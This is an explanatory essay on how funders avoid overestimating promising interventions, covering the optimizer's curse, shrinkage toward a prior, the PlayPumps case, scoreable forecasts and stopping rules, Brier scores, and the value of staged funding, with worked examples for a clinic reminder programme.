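# Avoiding overconfidence in promising interventions: staged funding, pre-registered tests and explicit updating

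## Why first estimates of promising interventions are usually too high

Charities, governments and foundations estimate how much good different interventions would do, such as vaccination campaigns or tutoring schemes, and fund those with the highest estimates. When researchers test these interventions again, they usually find smaller effects. Exaggeration and poor measurement explain part of the drop. The rest would happen even if every analyst were careful and honest, because anyone who picks the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high by chance.

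The problem is worse in a movement, where people and organisations put money, work and reputation into a shared cause. Members hear about new ideas from one another, especially the ones that look best, and they may build campaigns and careers on a first result before anyone has repeated it.

### What a funder learns from a pilot

Suppose a charity sends patients reminders before their clinic appointments, and attendance rises by 10 percentage points in its pilot. Attendance might have risen anyway, because the rains ended or the clinic hired another nurse. The charity needs to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the reminders. A randomised trial shows this by using chance to decide who gets reminders, for instance with a coin toss for each patient. Apart from the reminders, the two groups then differ only by chance, so attendance among patients without reminders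 shows what it would have been among the others.

Chance still affects the estimate, and more so in a small trial. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance in sampling. In the reminder pilot it is 4 points. An estimate lands within two standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time, so a result of 10 points is compatible with a true effect of about 2 to 18 points.

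Before it began, the charity also knew that similar programmes raise attendance by 2 points on average, and that their true effects vary around that average with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3 points. A belief held before seeing evidence is called a prior, and the belief after updating on the evidence is called a posterior. Running the reminders at full scale would cost $4m, and each point of attendance is worth $1m to the charity. If the charity takes the pilot result at face value, it spends $4m and expects $10m of benefit.

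### The optimiser's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this selection problem the optimizer's curse. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who takes value estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to decide where to give and work, reproduces their illustration in its entry on the curse.

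An analyst estimates the value of three options, each of which is actually worth zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is negative only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. On average it is 0.85, so the analyst expects a value of 0.85 and gets zero, even though each estimate was unbiased before the analyst chose among them.

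The gap widens with the number of options. The highest of ten such estimates averages about 1.5, and the highest of a hundred about 2.5, although the true value is still zero. The gap is also proportional to the size of the errors.

Real differences in value between options reduce the optimizer's curse but don't remove it. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is only 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their 2006 article, which gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. Most new interventions are closer to the first case, because their pilots are small and the differences between them are modest relative to the noise.

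The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the analyst may well be choosing the right option, even though its expected payoff is overestimated. A funder with a fixed budget and three equally noisy options could therefore ignore the curse, but a funder deciding whether to spend the money at all could not, because that decision depends on the size of the payoff. Gelman agrees with a commenter that the winner's curse in bidding has a similar mathematical structure, since the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid is often the one that most underestimated the cost.

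### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. Statisticians call the result shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards the average of similar cases, and pulls harder the noisier the estimate is. When both the prior and the error follow the bell curve, the calculation takes two lines:

weight on the new estimate = (prior SD)² ÷ [(prior SD)² + (standard error)²]

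posterior average = prior average + weight × (new estimate − prior average)

For the reminder programme, the prior average is 2 points, the prior standard deviation (SD) is 3, and the pilot's standard error is 4. The weight on the pilot result is therefore 9 ÷ (9 + 16) = 0.36. The pilot's estimate of 10 points is 8 above the prior average, so the updated estimate is 2 + 0.36 × 8, or about 4.9 points. The posterior SD is the prior SD multiplied by the square root of one minus the weight, which gives 2.4.

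The programme still looks worth funding, but only marginally. Its expected net value at full scale drops from $6m to about $0.9m, and there is roughly a 36% chance that the true effect is below the 4 points needed to cover the cost.

The formula doesn't include the number of pilots the charity looked through before it found this one. It doesn't need to if the prior is right, because the posterior is then correct on average for every option, including the one with the highest estimate. In Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options, the true values have no spread, so the correct weight is zero, every estimate shrinks to zero, and the disappointment disappears.

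Shrinkage can also reorder the options. Say the same charity had tried longer opening hours in a larger pilot and measured a gain of 7 points with a standard error of 1.5. The pilot result then gets a weight of 0.8, and the estimate becomes 6.0. Longer hours, which had looked 3 points worse than reminders, now look about 1 point better. Ranking interventions by their raw results favours the ones with the weakest evidence, because chance is most likely to inflate those results by a lot.

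### When the prior is wrong

The correction is only as good as the prior, and with noisy evidence the prior does most of the work. Here is the same pilot result under four different priors, with the uncorrected result for comparison:

| Average of similar programmes | SD of their true effects | Weight on the pilot | Estimated effect (points) | Net value at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.36 | 4.9 | +$0.9m |
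| 0 | 3 | 0.36 | 3.6 | −$0.4m |
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 2.5 | −$1.5m |
| 2 | 6 | 0.69 | 7.5 | +$3.5m |
| no prior | – | 1 | 10 | +$6.0m |

A prior that is too narrow will pull the estimate for an exceptional programme down too far, while one that is too wide will leave in too much of the pilot's lucky error. The prior can also easily be too optimistic, because if it is based on published results from similar programmes, those results have been through the same selection as the pilot and their average is also too high.

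Chris Smith, who worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell for two and a half years and was the point person for its main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of that time, thinks shrinkage is often unworkable. In his Coverage Critic essay, *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts that it may be excellent for an organisation with many past forecasts and precise measurements of what followed. Philanthropists seldom have either, and nobody could have collected them for a novel cause, so people guess. When Smith estimated the chance that anyone will copy a human brain into software in his lifetime, he went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, then settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He thinks putting numbers like that into a formula makes people feel they have a method, and he would rather favour options that look good under several different models and then test them.

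In the comments on the forum version of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, one reader argued that a prior can always be specified and that any correction for the curse has to use probability, explicitly or implicitly. The reader added that choosing the option that looks good under the most models brings the curse back in another form, because the option with the highest count will also have had some luck. Chris Smith replied that the difficulty was defending any particular prior, and that he had no complete solution.

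GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that GiveWell discounts individual inputs by judgement instead of applying a formal correction to the final figure. One trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell counts 13% of that effect, because no other study has replicated it and the gains in schooling look too small to produce it. (In the terms of the formula, this equals a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of about two fifths of the trial's standard error.) For a malaria drug programme backed by several consistent trials, it uses the result almost unchanged. GiveWell concedes that it cannot check whether the discounts bring its estimates closer to the truth, since it almost never observes the true value.

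Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for critiques of its work, proposed instead that it put a probability distribution on every input and rank programmes by a cautious figure such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell answers that this would count the same doubt twice. For example, the 20th percentile of the shrunk estimate for the reminder programme is about 2.9 points, so a funder who made both adjustments would reject a programme that it believed to be worth 4.9. The blog post *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues, by contrast, that putting distributions on all the inputs would make an explicit version of Smith and Winkler's correction possible.

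Chris Smith is right that a guessed prior does not justify two decimal places. But taking the pilot's 10 points at face value amounts to using a prior of unlimited width, and hardly anybody believes that clinic reminders are as likely to raise attendance by 60 points as by 2. It is more sensible to run the formula with several defensible priors, as in the table. If the decision is the same under all of them, the choice of prior matters little. If it changes, as it does here, the funder needs better evidence. A shrunk estimate can rise again as further results arrive.

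### Why movements hold on to high estimates

An analyst working alone can quickly shrink an estimate if she knows how similar programmes have done and doesn't mind what the answer is. Members of a movement often lack both advantages. Organisations publicise the pilot that worked and rarely the one that did nothing, so a supporter may be looking at the best of twenty results without knowing that there were twenty. Fundraisers have built appeals around the first figure, and a charity that lowers its own number while others keep theirs can expect to lose donations. People who vouched for the idea risk looking like poor judges. In a group held together by a cause, many people keep their doubts about the number private because they could seem to be doubting the cause. People also feel pressure to carry on because of the money already spent, a tendency known as escalation of commitment.

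### PlayPumps

The PlayPump is a children's roundabout that pumps water from a borehole into a 2,500-litre tank as it spins. Advertising on the sides of the tank was meant to pay for maintenance. Stanford Biodesign's case study *PlayPumps International* (2012) reports that Trevor Field, an advertising executive working in South Africa, licensed the design in 1994 and that his company won a World Bank award in 2000. UN News' *Carousels will pump drinking water in Mozambique through new UN project* (2005) announced pumps for 60 schools and described the concept as already "hugely successful" in South Africa and Swaziland. In September 2006 Laura Bush, then First Lady of the United States, announced $16.4m for the pumps from American government agencies and private foundations, including the Case Foundation. The target was 4,000 pumps in ten African countries by 2010, serving up to 10 million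 people.

That target comes to 2,500 people per pump. The promoters' own website listed the pump's top output as 1,400 litres an hour, so ten hours of non-stop spinning would yield under 6 litres per person. People in Mozambique reported that filling the tank took about four hours, which lowers the figure to 2.5 litres.

UNICEF, which had helped to bring the pumps to Mozambique, sent evaluators to three countries in August and September 2007, a year after the pledge. UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) found that the pump was robustly built and rarely broke down. It also put the price at about $14,000, up from $6,500 two years earlier and enough for several boreholes with ordinary handpumps. Many of the new pumps replaced handpumps, so the right comparison was with the old pump, which a film of happy children beside running water doesn't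 show. At 63% of the sites visited in Zambia, users said they would have preferred to keep the handpump. An aid worker in Malawi, whom Stanford Biodesign cites, timed a man filling a 20-litre bucket, which took 3 minutes 27 seconds with the PlayPump and 28 seconds with a handpump. UNICEF's evaluators recommended keeping the PlayPump in a pilot phase outside South Africa.

In 2008 the Swiss consultancy Skat examined the roughly 100 PlayPumps in Mozambique. In *Evaluation of the PlayPumps installed in Mozambique*, Erpf and Obiols (2008) found the concept appealing but questioned whether children at play supply enough energy. Stanford Biodesign, drawing on Skat's work, reports that users said the time they needed to collect water had risen from 47 minutes to 114. It also reports that children who had been sitting on the roundabout chatting rushed to spin it when the evaluators walked up, so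 a visiting donor would have seen the pump at its best.

FRONTLINE/World's television report *Southern Africa* said that the promoters stepped up their fundraising despite the negative findings, and that Jean Case began by showing potential funders the programme's own admiring 2005 film. In October 2009 the water coordinator of the American aid agency USAID said in FRONTLINE/World's *Interview with Carl Mitchell of USAID* that 117 pumps were operating, out of the 650 the agency had planned to fund. He relied on USAID's Pretoria office and the PlayPumps organisation itself for news of how they were doing. USAID had by then paid out $4.5m of the $10m it had pledged. The rollout ended that autumn.

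People involved have since spoken frankly about what kept the project going. Kristina Gubic, once the communications manager in South Africa, said in FRONTLINE/World's *Interview with Kristina Gubic* that she regretted the lack of more pilot work. She thought donors liked the pump because it was simple and visible, and that admitting flaws was not part of development culture. The reporter Amy Costello, who made the 2005 film, said in FRONTLINE/World's *Interview With Amy Costello* that the story had stayed close to her heart after years of covering war and AIDS. Case (2019) wrote in *The Value of Acknowledging Philanthropic Failures*, "We loved the technology." Her 2009 letter for the Case Foundation had mentioned maintenance problems and a slower timetable. In May 2010 she went further in *The Painful Acknowledgement of Coming Up Short* (2010), admitting that the organisation had missed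 its goals, that one worries about "the court of public opinion", and that philanthropists tend to hide their mistakes.

The pumps had some use. Costello concluded that they work best at large schools, as a second source of water, and Roundabout Water Solutions' *Why Clean Water Matters* counts more than 640 installed in South Africa, Lesotho and Malawi. Shrinkage could not have helped the donors, because they had no measured effect to shrink. They had an attractive idea and some successful sites, but no comparison with a handpump until after the pledge.

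### The practices in order

Funders and organisers use several methods, roughly in the following order, to catch such errors before they become expensive. Before spending anything, they write down forecasts, as dated probabilities or ranges that can be checked later, and stopping rules, which specify the results that will end or shrink the funding. They divide the money into stages and release each stage only when stated conditions hold. They compare the intervention's results with what would have happened without it, first in a small trial and then at scale, and publish their analysis plan before anyone sees the results. While the programme runs, they use independent data to check whether it reaches people and whether people use it. They revise the estimate as results come in, decide whether to continue, cut or stop the programme, and publish the decision with their reasons.

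## Writing forecasts and stopping rules before the money is spent

A target such as the PlayPump's 4,000 pumps by 2010 doesn't include how likely anyone thinks it is to be met, or which findings would make the funders stop. Funders also need a forecast and a stopping rule.

In September 2006 the funders could have forecast, say, a 70% chance that a PlayPump would fill a bucket at least as fast as a handpump at most of the first 40 sites, and agreed to hold back the rest of the money if it didn't. Timing both pumps with a stopwatch could have settled the question within weeks. An aid worker who later did this in Malawi found the handpump about seven times faster. Fair forecasts and stopping rules are harder to write once the pumps are in the ground. People who know a result tend to remember expecting something close to it, and a funder who has paid for 500 pumps will find reasons to accept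 a finding that would have put them off at the start.

### Wording a forecast so that someone can score it

Suppose the charity behind the reminder programme plans a larger randomised trial, and its director writes: "We are confident that reminders will substantially improve attendance as we expand." Almost any result would fit that sentence. Here it is next to a version that someone could score:

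| Part | Director's version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "attendance" | Share of booked appointments that patients keep |
| Measure | none | Clinic registers: patients assigned by chance to get reminders, minus patients assigned to get none |
| Date | "as we expand" | Appointments from 1 March to 31 August 2027, result due by 31 October 2027 |
| Probability or range | "confident", "substantially" | 80% chance that the gain is between 1 and 9 points |
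| Who resolves it | nobody | The trial's statistician, who doesn't work for the charity |
| Decision | none | Below 3.5 points, the funder won't pay for full scale |

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, includes an optional table for forecasts in each internal grant write-up. Staff enter a prediction, its probability as a percentage and a deadline, preferably a calendar date, and later mark the prediction true, false or not assessed (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*).

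Even with a form, people write predictions that are hard to score. One Open Philanthropy example gave a 60% chance that a grantee would hire analysts and other support staff within three months, and two or three senior associates and a communications person within six to nine. If the grantee hires everyone except the communications person, the scorer has to guess whether the author would have counted the prediction as correct. Three separate predictions would fix this and show which hires the author was worried about.

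GiveWell ran into two other problems with its forecast for a January 2022 grant to Evidence Action, a charity that runs chlorine dispensers at water points. According to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), its researchers gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 their best guess of the programme's cost-effectiveness would be "equal to or greater than 6x to 8x cash", meaning at least six to eight times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. The threshold is a range, so it isn't clear how to score an estimate of seven. The forecast also depended on GiveWell updating its analysis by April 2023, which it didn't do because too little new data had come in. GiveWell could have fixed the forecast by naming one number and stating what would happen if the update was late.

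A question can also look precise and still have two meanings. In April 2025 GiveWell gave the Forecasting Research Institute $200,808 to ask experts what a hypothetical trial of chlorine dispensers in Nigeria would find about deaths among children under five. GiveWell's page on the grant, *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025), calls a shared understanding of the question a "deceptively difficult problem". Among other things, GiveWell had to settle whether to ask about everyone offered chlorine in the trial or only the people who use it. The same ambiguity would matter for the reminders. If a third of the phone numbers in the clinic's records are wrong, a gain of 4.9 points among everyone assigned to get a reminder is a gain of about 7.3 points among those who received one, so two forecasters who agree about the reminders could still write down different numbers.

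People writing forecasts most often leave out the decision that the forecast should inform. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools points out that a candidate's chance of winning an election can move from 45% to 60% without any clear implication for what most people should do. A funder can test its forecasts by asking what it would do differently if the probability were half as high. If it would do nothing differently, the forecast may still train the forecaster's judgement, but it won't change how the money is spent.

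The forecasts most relevant to a funding decision compare what would happen with and without the funding. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) does this for 18 AI safety proposals that were open for donations on 31 July 2026. For each proposal, it forecasts the same outcome if the reader gives nothing, makes a partial donation or meets the funding goal. The forecast for giving nothing allows for other donors stepping in, so the gap between the forecasts estimates what the donation would change. This estimate can't be scored directly, because the donor will make only one of the three choices and the other two outcomes won't be observed. The method also leaves out proposals that don't fit the chosen outcome, such as shared workspaces and projects to raise awareness.

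### The reminder programme's forecast and stopping rule

After shrinking the pilot result, the charity believes that reminders add 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4. It plans a trial large enough to bring the standard error down from 4 points to 1.8. The trial's result could differ from 4.9 because the true effect differs from 4.9, or because of chance in the trial itself. Independent uncertainties combine as squares:

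SD of the trial's result = √(2.4² + 1.8²) = √9 = 3

For a bell curve, 80% of results fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the 80% range is 4.9 ± 3.8, or about 1 to 9 points. This is wider than most people would guess, and it includes results that would make the programme a clear waste of money and others that would make it a bargain.

At full scale the programme breaks even at 4 points. It would be natural to set the stopping rule at 4 too, but the trial will not be the only evidence. The charity will combine the result with what it already believes, using the same formula as before:

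weight on the trial = 2.4² ÷ (2.4² + 1.8²) = 0.64

revised estimate = 4.9 + 0.64 × (trial result − 4.9)

If the trial finds 3.5 points, the revised estimate is exactly 4, the minimum at which the programme is worth its cost. The stopping rule is therefore to stop if the trial finds less than 3.5 points. That threshold is 1.4 points below the centre of the forecast, a little less than half a standard deviation, and the chance of a result that low is about 32%. The funder should write this probability next to the rule, because people who have agreed in advance that there is a roughly one in three chance of stopping are less likely to treat it as a scandal when it happens.

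The rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. If reminders really add 6 points, there is an 8% chance that the trial finds less than 3.5 and the funder drops a good programme. If they really add only 2, there is a 20% chance that the trial finds more than 3.5 and the funder pays for a bad one. A larger trial would reduce both errors.

A sharp threshold does little harm in borderline cases, even though a result of 3.4 is hardly different evidence from a result of 3.6. By going ahead, the funder would expect to lose about $0.07m at 3.4 and to gain about $0.06m at 3.6. It is more important that the funder stops after a result of 1 or 2 points.

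The threshold matches the smallest statistically significant result in this trial (1.96 × 1.8, or about 3.5) only by coincidence. A much larger trial could find a highly significant gain of 2 points, and the programme would still cost twice what it was worth.

The threshold depends on the prior, which is the best reason to fix the prior early. With a prior average of 0 instead of 2, the trial would have to find 4.2 points. With a prior standard deviation of 6 instead of 3, it would need only 3.0. With a standard deviation of 1 it would need 9.3, which is so unlikely under that prior that a sceptic who held it shouldn't pay for the trial. If the trial then found 3.2, a supporter of the programme could sincerely come to believe that the old prior was too narrow and that reminders had passed. Someone who wanted the money for another project could just as easily decide that the old prior was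 too generous. If the prior is written down in advance, they have to argue about it before they know which side it helps.

The rule also needs a deadline. GiveWell concluded from its own forecasts that both it and the organisations it funds are often too optimistic about timelines. If the rule takes effect only when a result arrives, a late trial can keep a programme going indefinitely, so the funder might add that payments pause if there is no result by 31 October 2027. The funder should also list in advance the few events that would void the rule, such as a software fault that stopped most of the messages from going out, because people can find something unusual about almost any trial after a disappointing result.

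### Calibration and the Brier score

Once enough forecasts have come due, the funder can check how good they were. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. But calibration isn't enough. If half of all grants meet their goals, a forecaster who gives every grant a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the funder choose between them.

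The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Each event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and that number, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

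Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency, and it is large when the forecaster sorts events into groups that happen at very different rates. Uncertainty depends only on the events. It equals the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, and peaks at 0.25 when half the events happen.

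A grant officer makes ten forecasts. She gives five events an 80% chance, and four happen. She gives the other five a 40% chance, and two happen. Her forecasts match these rates exactly, so miscalibration is 0. Six of the ten events happened, so uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The rates in her two groups, 80% and 40%, are each 20 points from the overall 60%, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Her Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20. If she had said 95% instead of 80%, resolution would have been the same, but the extra confidence would have raised her score to 0.21.

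### Open Philanthropy's record

By March 2022 Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants, from three to eight in a typical write-up. Of these, 1,345 had come due and staff had scored 743 as true or false. Prieto reports an average Brier score of 0.217. In slides for a workshop that June, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, splits it into the three parts:

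0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

The miscalibration of 0.004 is small, a typical gap of about six percentage points between the probability that staff stated and the frequency with which the events happened. Uncertainty is at its maximum because about half of the predictions came true. Resolution is weak, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Staff had a fair sense of how much they didn't know, but they weren't very good at telling which grants would succeed. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, whereas resolution takes research, and staff produced most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. For comparison, untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament on world events, scored 0.21 on a different set of questions.

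The forecasters went wrong most clearly when they were nearly certain. Events to which they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight such predictions, so about three must have failed. If each had really had a 90% chance, three or more would fail about 4% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But eight cases are far too few to show how large the bias is. The events they considered least likely, with an average forecast of 6%, happened 12% of the time. Prieto advises the typical forecaster at Open Philanthropy to lower any probability that feels almost certain.

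These results rely on scores that the forecasters mostly gave themselves. The forecaster was usually the funder's main contact with the grantee, and so the only person who could easily find out what had happened. Forecasters also chose their own questions, and could pick easy ones or read ambiguous outcomes generously without noticing. Another 487 predictions were overdue, many of them waiting for the grant's renewal, and staff had marked 115 as not assessed, so the scored predictions may not be typical. Prieto adds that he formed his hypotheses after looking at the data. The true score is probably somewhat worse than 0.217.

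Staff hoped that scoring their forecasts would make them better forecasters, but Prieto notes in his slides that they did not seem to be getting more accurate over time. He lists other reasons to keep forecasting. Decision-makers can tell what a colleague means by "likely", and they can compare a grantee's progress with what the funder expected at the start. When nobody can measure the impact of a grant, the forecasts still give the funder something to check.

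Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a second review. On 30 March 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, which paid for outside work on forecasting. It says its own grantmakers still often forecast the outcomes of grants, so it should by now have several more years of predictions to score.

### GiveWell's forecasts in public

GiveWell publishes its forecasts on the public page for each grant. For its chlorination grant, it gave an 80% chance that at least five subject experts would take part by September 2025, a 60% chance that at least ten would, and a 40% chance that the experts' pooled estimate would be at least 20% above or below its own. The last forecast is closely tied to a decision, because it estimates the chance that GiveWell will need to rethink.

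GiveWell made 660 grant forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and 198 of them had resolved when it first reviewed them as a group. Events its researchers thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than forecast (25% of the time, against an average forecast of 17%), and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. Open Philanthropy's forecasts showed the same mild overconfidence. When an overconfident group gives a programme a 17% chance of failing, that risk deserves more attention than it would normally get.

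In October 2024 GiveWell began posting some of its questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit probabilities. The questions have clear thresholds, such as whether chlorination devices will serve at least 5.8 million people in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh at the end of the programme's fourth year. Metaculus and outside donors offered prizes, which came to $3,500, for the most useful comments, and three GiveWell researchers judged each comment without seeing who had written it. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series* suggests that GiveWell got more from the arguments than from the probabilities. The top comment listed ways in which a study of reading glasses could be biased, including conflicts of interest and the lack of blinding. Another commenter seemed to think that a programme would build new water points, when it would only add chlorinators to existing ones,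 and GiveWell took this as a sign that it had explained the grant badly.

It is less clear how much forecasts change what funders do. When GiveWell paid outside forecasters to predict levels of spending, it estimated only a 20% chance that their answers would change even one grant decision by March 2026. Some of Prieto's colleagues also doubted the value of writing predictions because they saw little connection with decisions. A stopping rule makes that connection by stating in advance which results would end the funding.

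### Who predicts trial results well

A funder who wants to forecast a trial's result might ask experts in the field. The largest body of evidence on how well experts predict results comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies before the results are known and ask others to predict them. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Of the 100 projects, 66 had results.

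On average the forecasters overestimated the effects. Academics were more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate, which Vivalt (2025) attributes to particular overconfident people whom she and DellaVigna could follow across studies. A panel of motivated regular forecasters did better than the rest, although repeat forecasters in general did not.

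Forecasts can greatly overestimate the effects of interventions like the reminders. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists had predicted the results of experiments. One covered 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to messages, forms and letters. The scientists expected the average nudge to raise the share of people who did the desired thing by 4.98 percentage points, but the actual rise was 1.61. Even scientists who had run more than five such trials overestimated the nudges by about 2.2 points. In another study, of text messages encouraging Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine, scientists expected 4.5 more vaccinations per hundred people, but the actual increase was 2.1. In both studies, a forecast of zero for every treatment would have had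 a much smaller average squared error.

Such forecasts are still useful to funders, because DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that the average forecast for a study predicted its actual effect quite well. Individual guesses are noisy and almost everyone guesses too high, but averaging removes much of the noise, and the average still separates stronger treatments from weaker ones. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with a good record, and they show how to use the result when planning a trial. Planning matters because the number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it is designed to detect. If the charity sized its trial to detect the pilot's 10 points, it would enrol about a quarter as many patients as it needs to detect 5, and would probably miss a real gain of that size.

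Discouraging information does not reliably correct forecasters' optimism. A team of political scientists asked 280 academics, graduate students and policy researchers to predict the results of a trial in Pakistan, in which provincial politicians recorded phone messages for their constituents and invited them to answer questions by pressing keys. The calls had no measurable effect on what voters thought of the politicians or the government, in a pilot or at larger scale. The forecasters typically expected effects several times larger than the trial found.

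The researchers randomly varied what people read and in what order. Some learned that there had been a pilot before they predicted the effects. Others first estimated how many people would pick up the phone and answer the question, which should have reminded them that many wouldn't. Neither change affected the predictions. Learning that the pilot had found nothing lowered people's estimates of how many constituents would respond, by 5 points for picking up the phone and 8 for answering the question. People who said they were unfamiliar with this kind of research cut the second estimate by 16 points, while those who said they were familiar with it hardly changed theirs.

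This was a single intervention, and experts differed from others on only one of the two measures of response. The prompts were also mild, and they did not give forecasters the average effect of similar programmes, which the reminder calculation uses. A funder would do better to put that average at the top of the form and ask forecasters to justify any departure from it than to ask them to be careful.

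### Forecasts that sell a grant

The person who writes the forecasts for a grant has usually spent weeks on the proposal and wants it approved. A forecast of 90% helps the case more than one of 65%, and the funding decision comes long before the outcome is known. The pressure is stronger in a movement, where the officer, the grantee and the committee may be friends who believe in the same cause. Grantees have the same incentive when a funder asks for their own predictions. Salesmanship could explain some of the overconfidence in Open Philanthropy's highest-probability forecasts, although its data can't distinguish it from honest error.

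The Brier score discourages exaggeration. An officer who believes the chance is 70% and writes 70% can expect a score of 0.21. If she writes 90%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, no better than if she had written 50%. But this works only if someone collects the scores and she cares about them. If she cares too much, she may choose questions with obvious answers to improve her average. Prieto is "very scared of Goodhart's Law" because his colleagues both choose and score their own questions, and a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. The score also gives all questions equal weight, so a correct guess about hiring an assistant counts as much as one about whether the programme works.

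Funders can remove much of the temptation by not letting the grant's advocate choose the questions. Every grant of a given type could come with the same few questions about the main outcome, the cost and the date of the first result, and someone other than the advocate could add one about the weakest step in the plan. At least one question should be about failure. Open Philanthropy's form invites staff to check their write-ups for "expectations or worries", yet only about 2% of their predictions were about something going wrong. For the reminder programme, the forecast of a 32% chance of hitting the stopping rule covers failure, and anyone who wanted to exaggerate the programme's promise would have to lower that number where others could see it.

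The committee can compare a forecast with a second probability, written down by someone who has not seen the first, or with the success rate of earlier grants at the same stage, if the fund has made enough of them for the rate to be meaningful. Finding a second forecaster who knows enough is difficult. Prieto notes that questions about a grant are often too detailed for outsiders, that much of the information is confidential, and that outside scorers who pester grantees could damage the funder's relationship with them. A large funder can use staff from another programme, and a small one might exchange forecasts with another funder.

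AI systems may soon make second forecasts cheap. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best AI forecasters came within 0.26 points per question of ten professionals on Metaculus, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 entrants did far worse, so the choice of forecasters matters. The questions were general rather than about grants, so a funder should first try such a system on its own past grants, without letting it look up the outcomes.

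When an advocate has made dozens of forecasts, the committee can also use that record to adjust new ones. If an advocate's 90% forecasts have come true 60% of the time over many grants, the committee should treat the next one as closer to 60%. Few advocates will have a long enough record for this, since even Open Philanthropy as a whole had only eight scored forecasts above 90%. Until then, the committee can ask what the advocate would agree to lose if the forecast is wrong, and write the answer into the stopping rule.

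## Dividing the money into stages with conditions

A funder cannot enforce a stopping rule after handing over all the money. Many funders therefore use staged funding, releasing the money in growing amounts and paying each amount only if the grantee has met stated conditions. The early stages cost money and delay the benefits of programmes that work. Whether staging is worth it depends on how likely an early result is to change the funder's decision, a likelihood the funder can estimate beforehand.

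### What the trial is worth to the reminder programme

After the pilot, the charity estimates an effect of 4.88 points. Each point is worth $1m, so expanding to full scale now for $4m has an expected net gain of $0.88m. The charity could instead run its larger trial first and expand only if the revised estimate is above 4 points.

Nobody knows the revised estimate before the trial, but the charity can calculate how far it is likely to move. The trial's result has a standard deviation of 3 points around 4.88, and the charity will move its estimate by 0.64 of any surprise:

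SD of the revised estimate = 0.64 × 3 = 1.92

The break-even point of 4 is 0.88 ÷ 1.92 = 0.46 standard deviations below the centre of this bell curve, so the revised estimate has a 67.7% chance of being above 4 and a 32.3% chance of being below. Estimates above 4 average 5.90, at which full scale gains $1.90m, and those below 4 average 2.75, at which full scale would lose $1.25m.

fund now = 0.677 × $1.90m − 0.323 × $1.25m = $0.88m

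test first = 0.677 × $1.90m − 0.323 × $0 = $1.29m

The trial is worth the difference, about $0.4m, before subtracting what it costs and what the charity loses by waiting. All of that value comes from avoiding the one case in three in which the charity would otherwise spend $4m on something worth $2.75m.

The same calculation helps choose the size of the trial. The table below assumes that the planned trial costs $0.2m and that cost is proportional to the number of patients.

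| Number of patients | Standard error (points) | Value of the trial | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the plan | 3.6 | $0.20m | $0.05m | $0.15m |
| As planned | 1.8 | $0.40m | $0.20m | $0.20m |
| Four times the plan | 0.9 | $0.52m | $0.80m | −$0.28m |

Even a trial that revealed the exact effect would be worth only $0.58m, and the planned trial already provides about 70% of that value. A funder who insists on the most precise evidence can easily spend more on it than the decision is worth.

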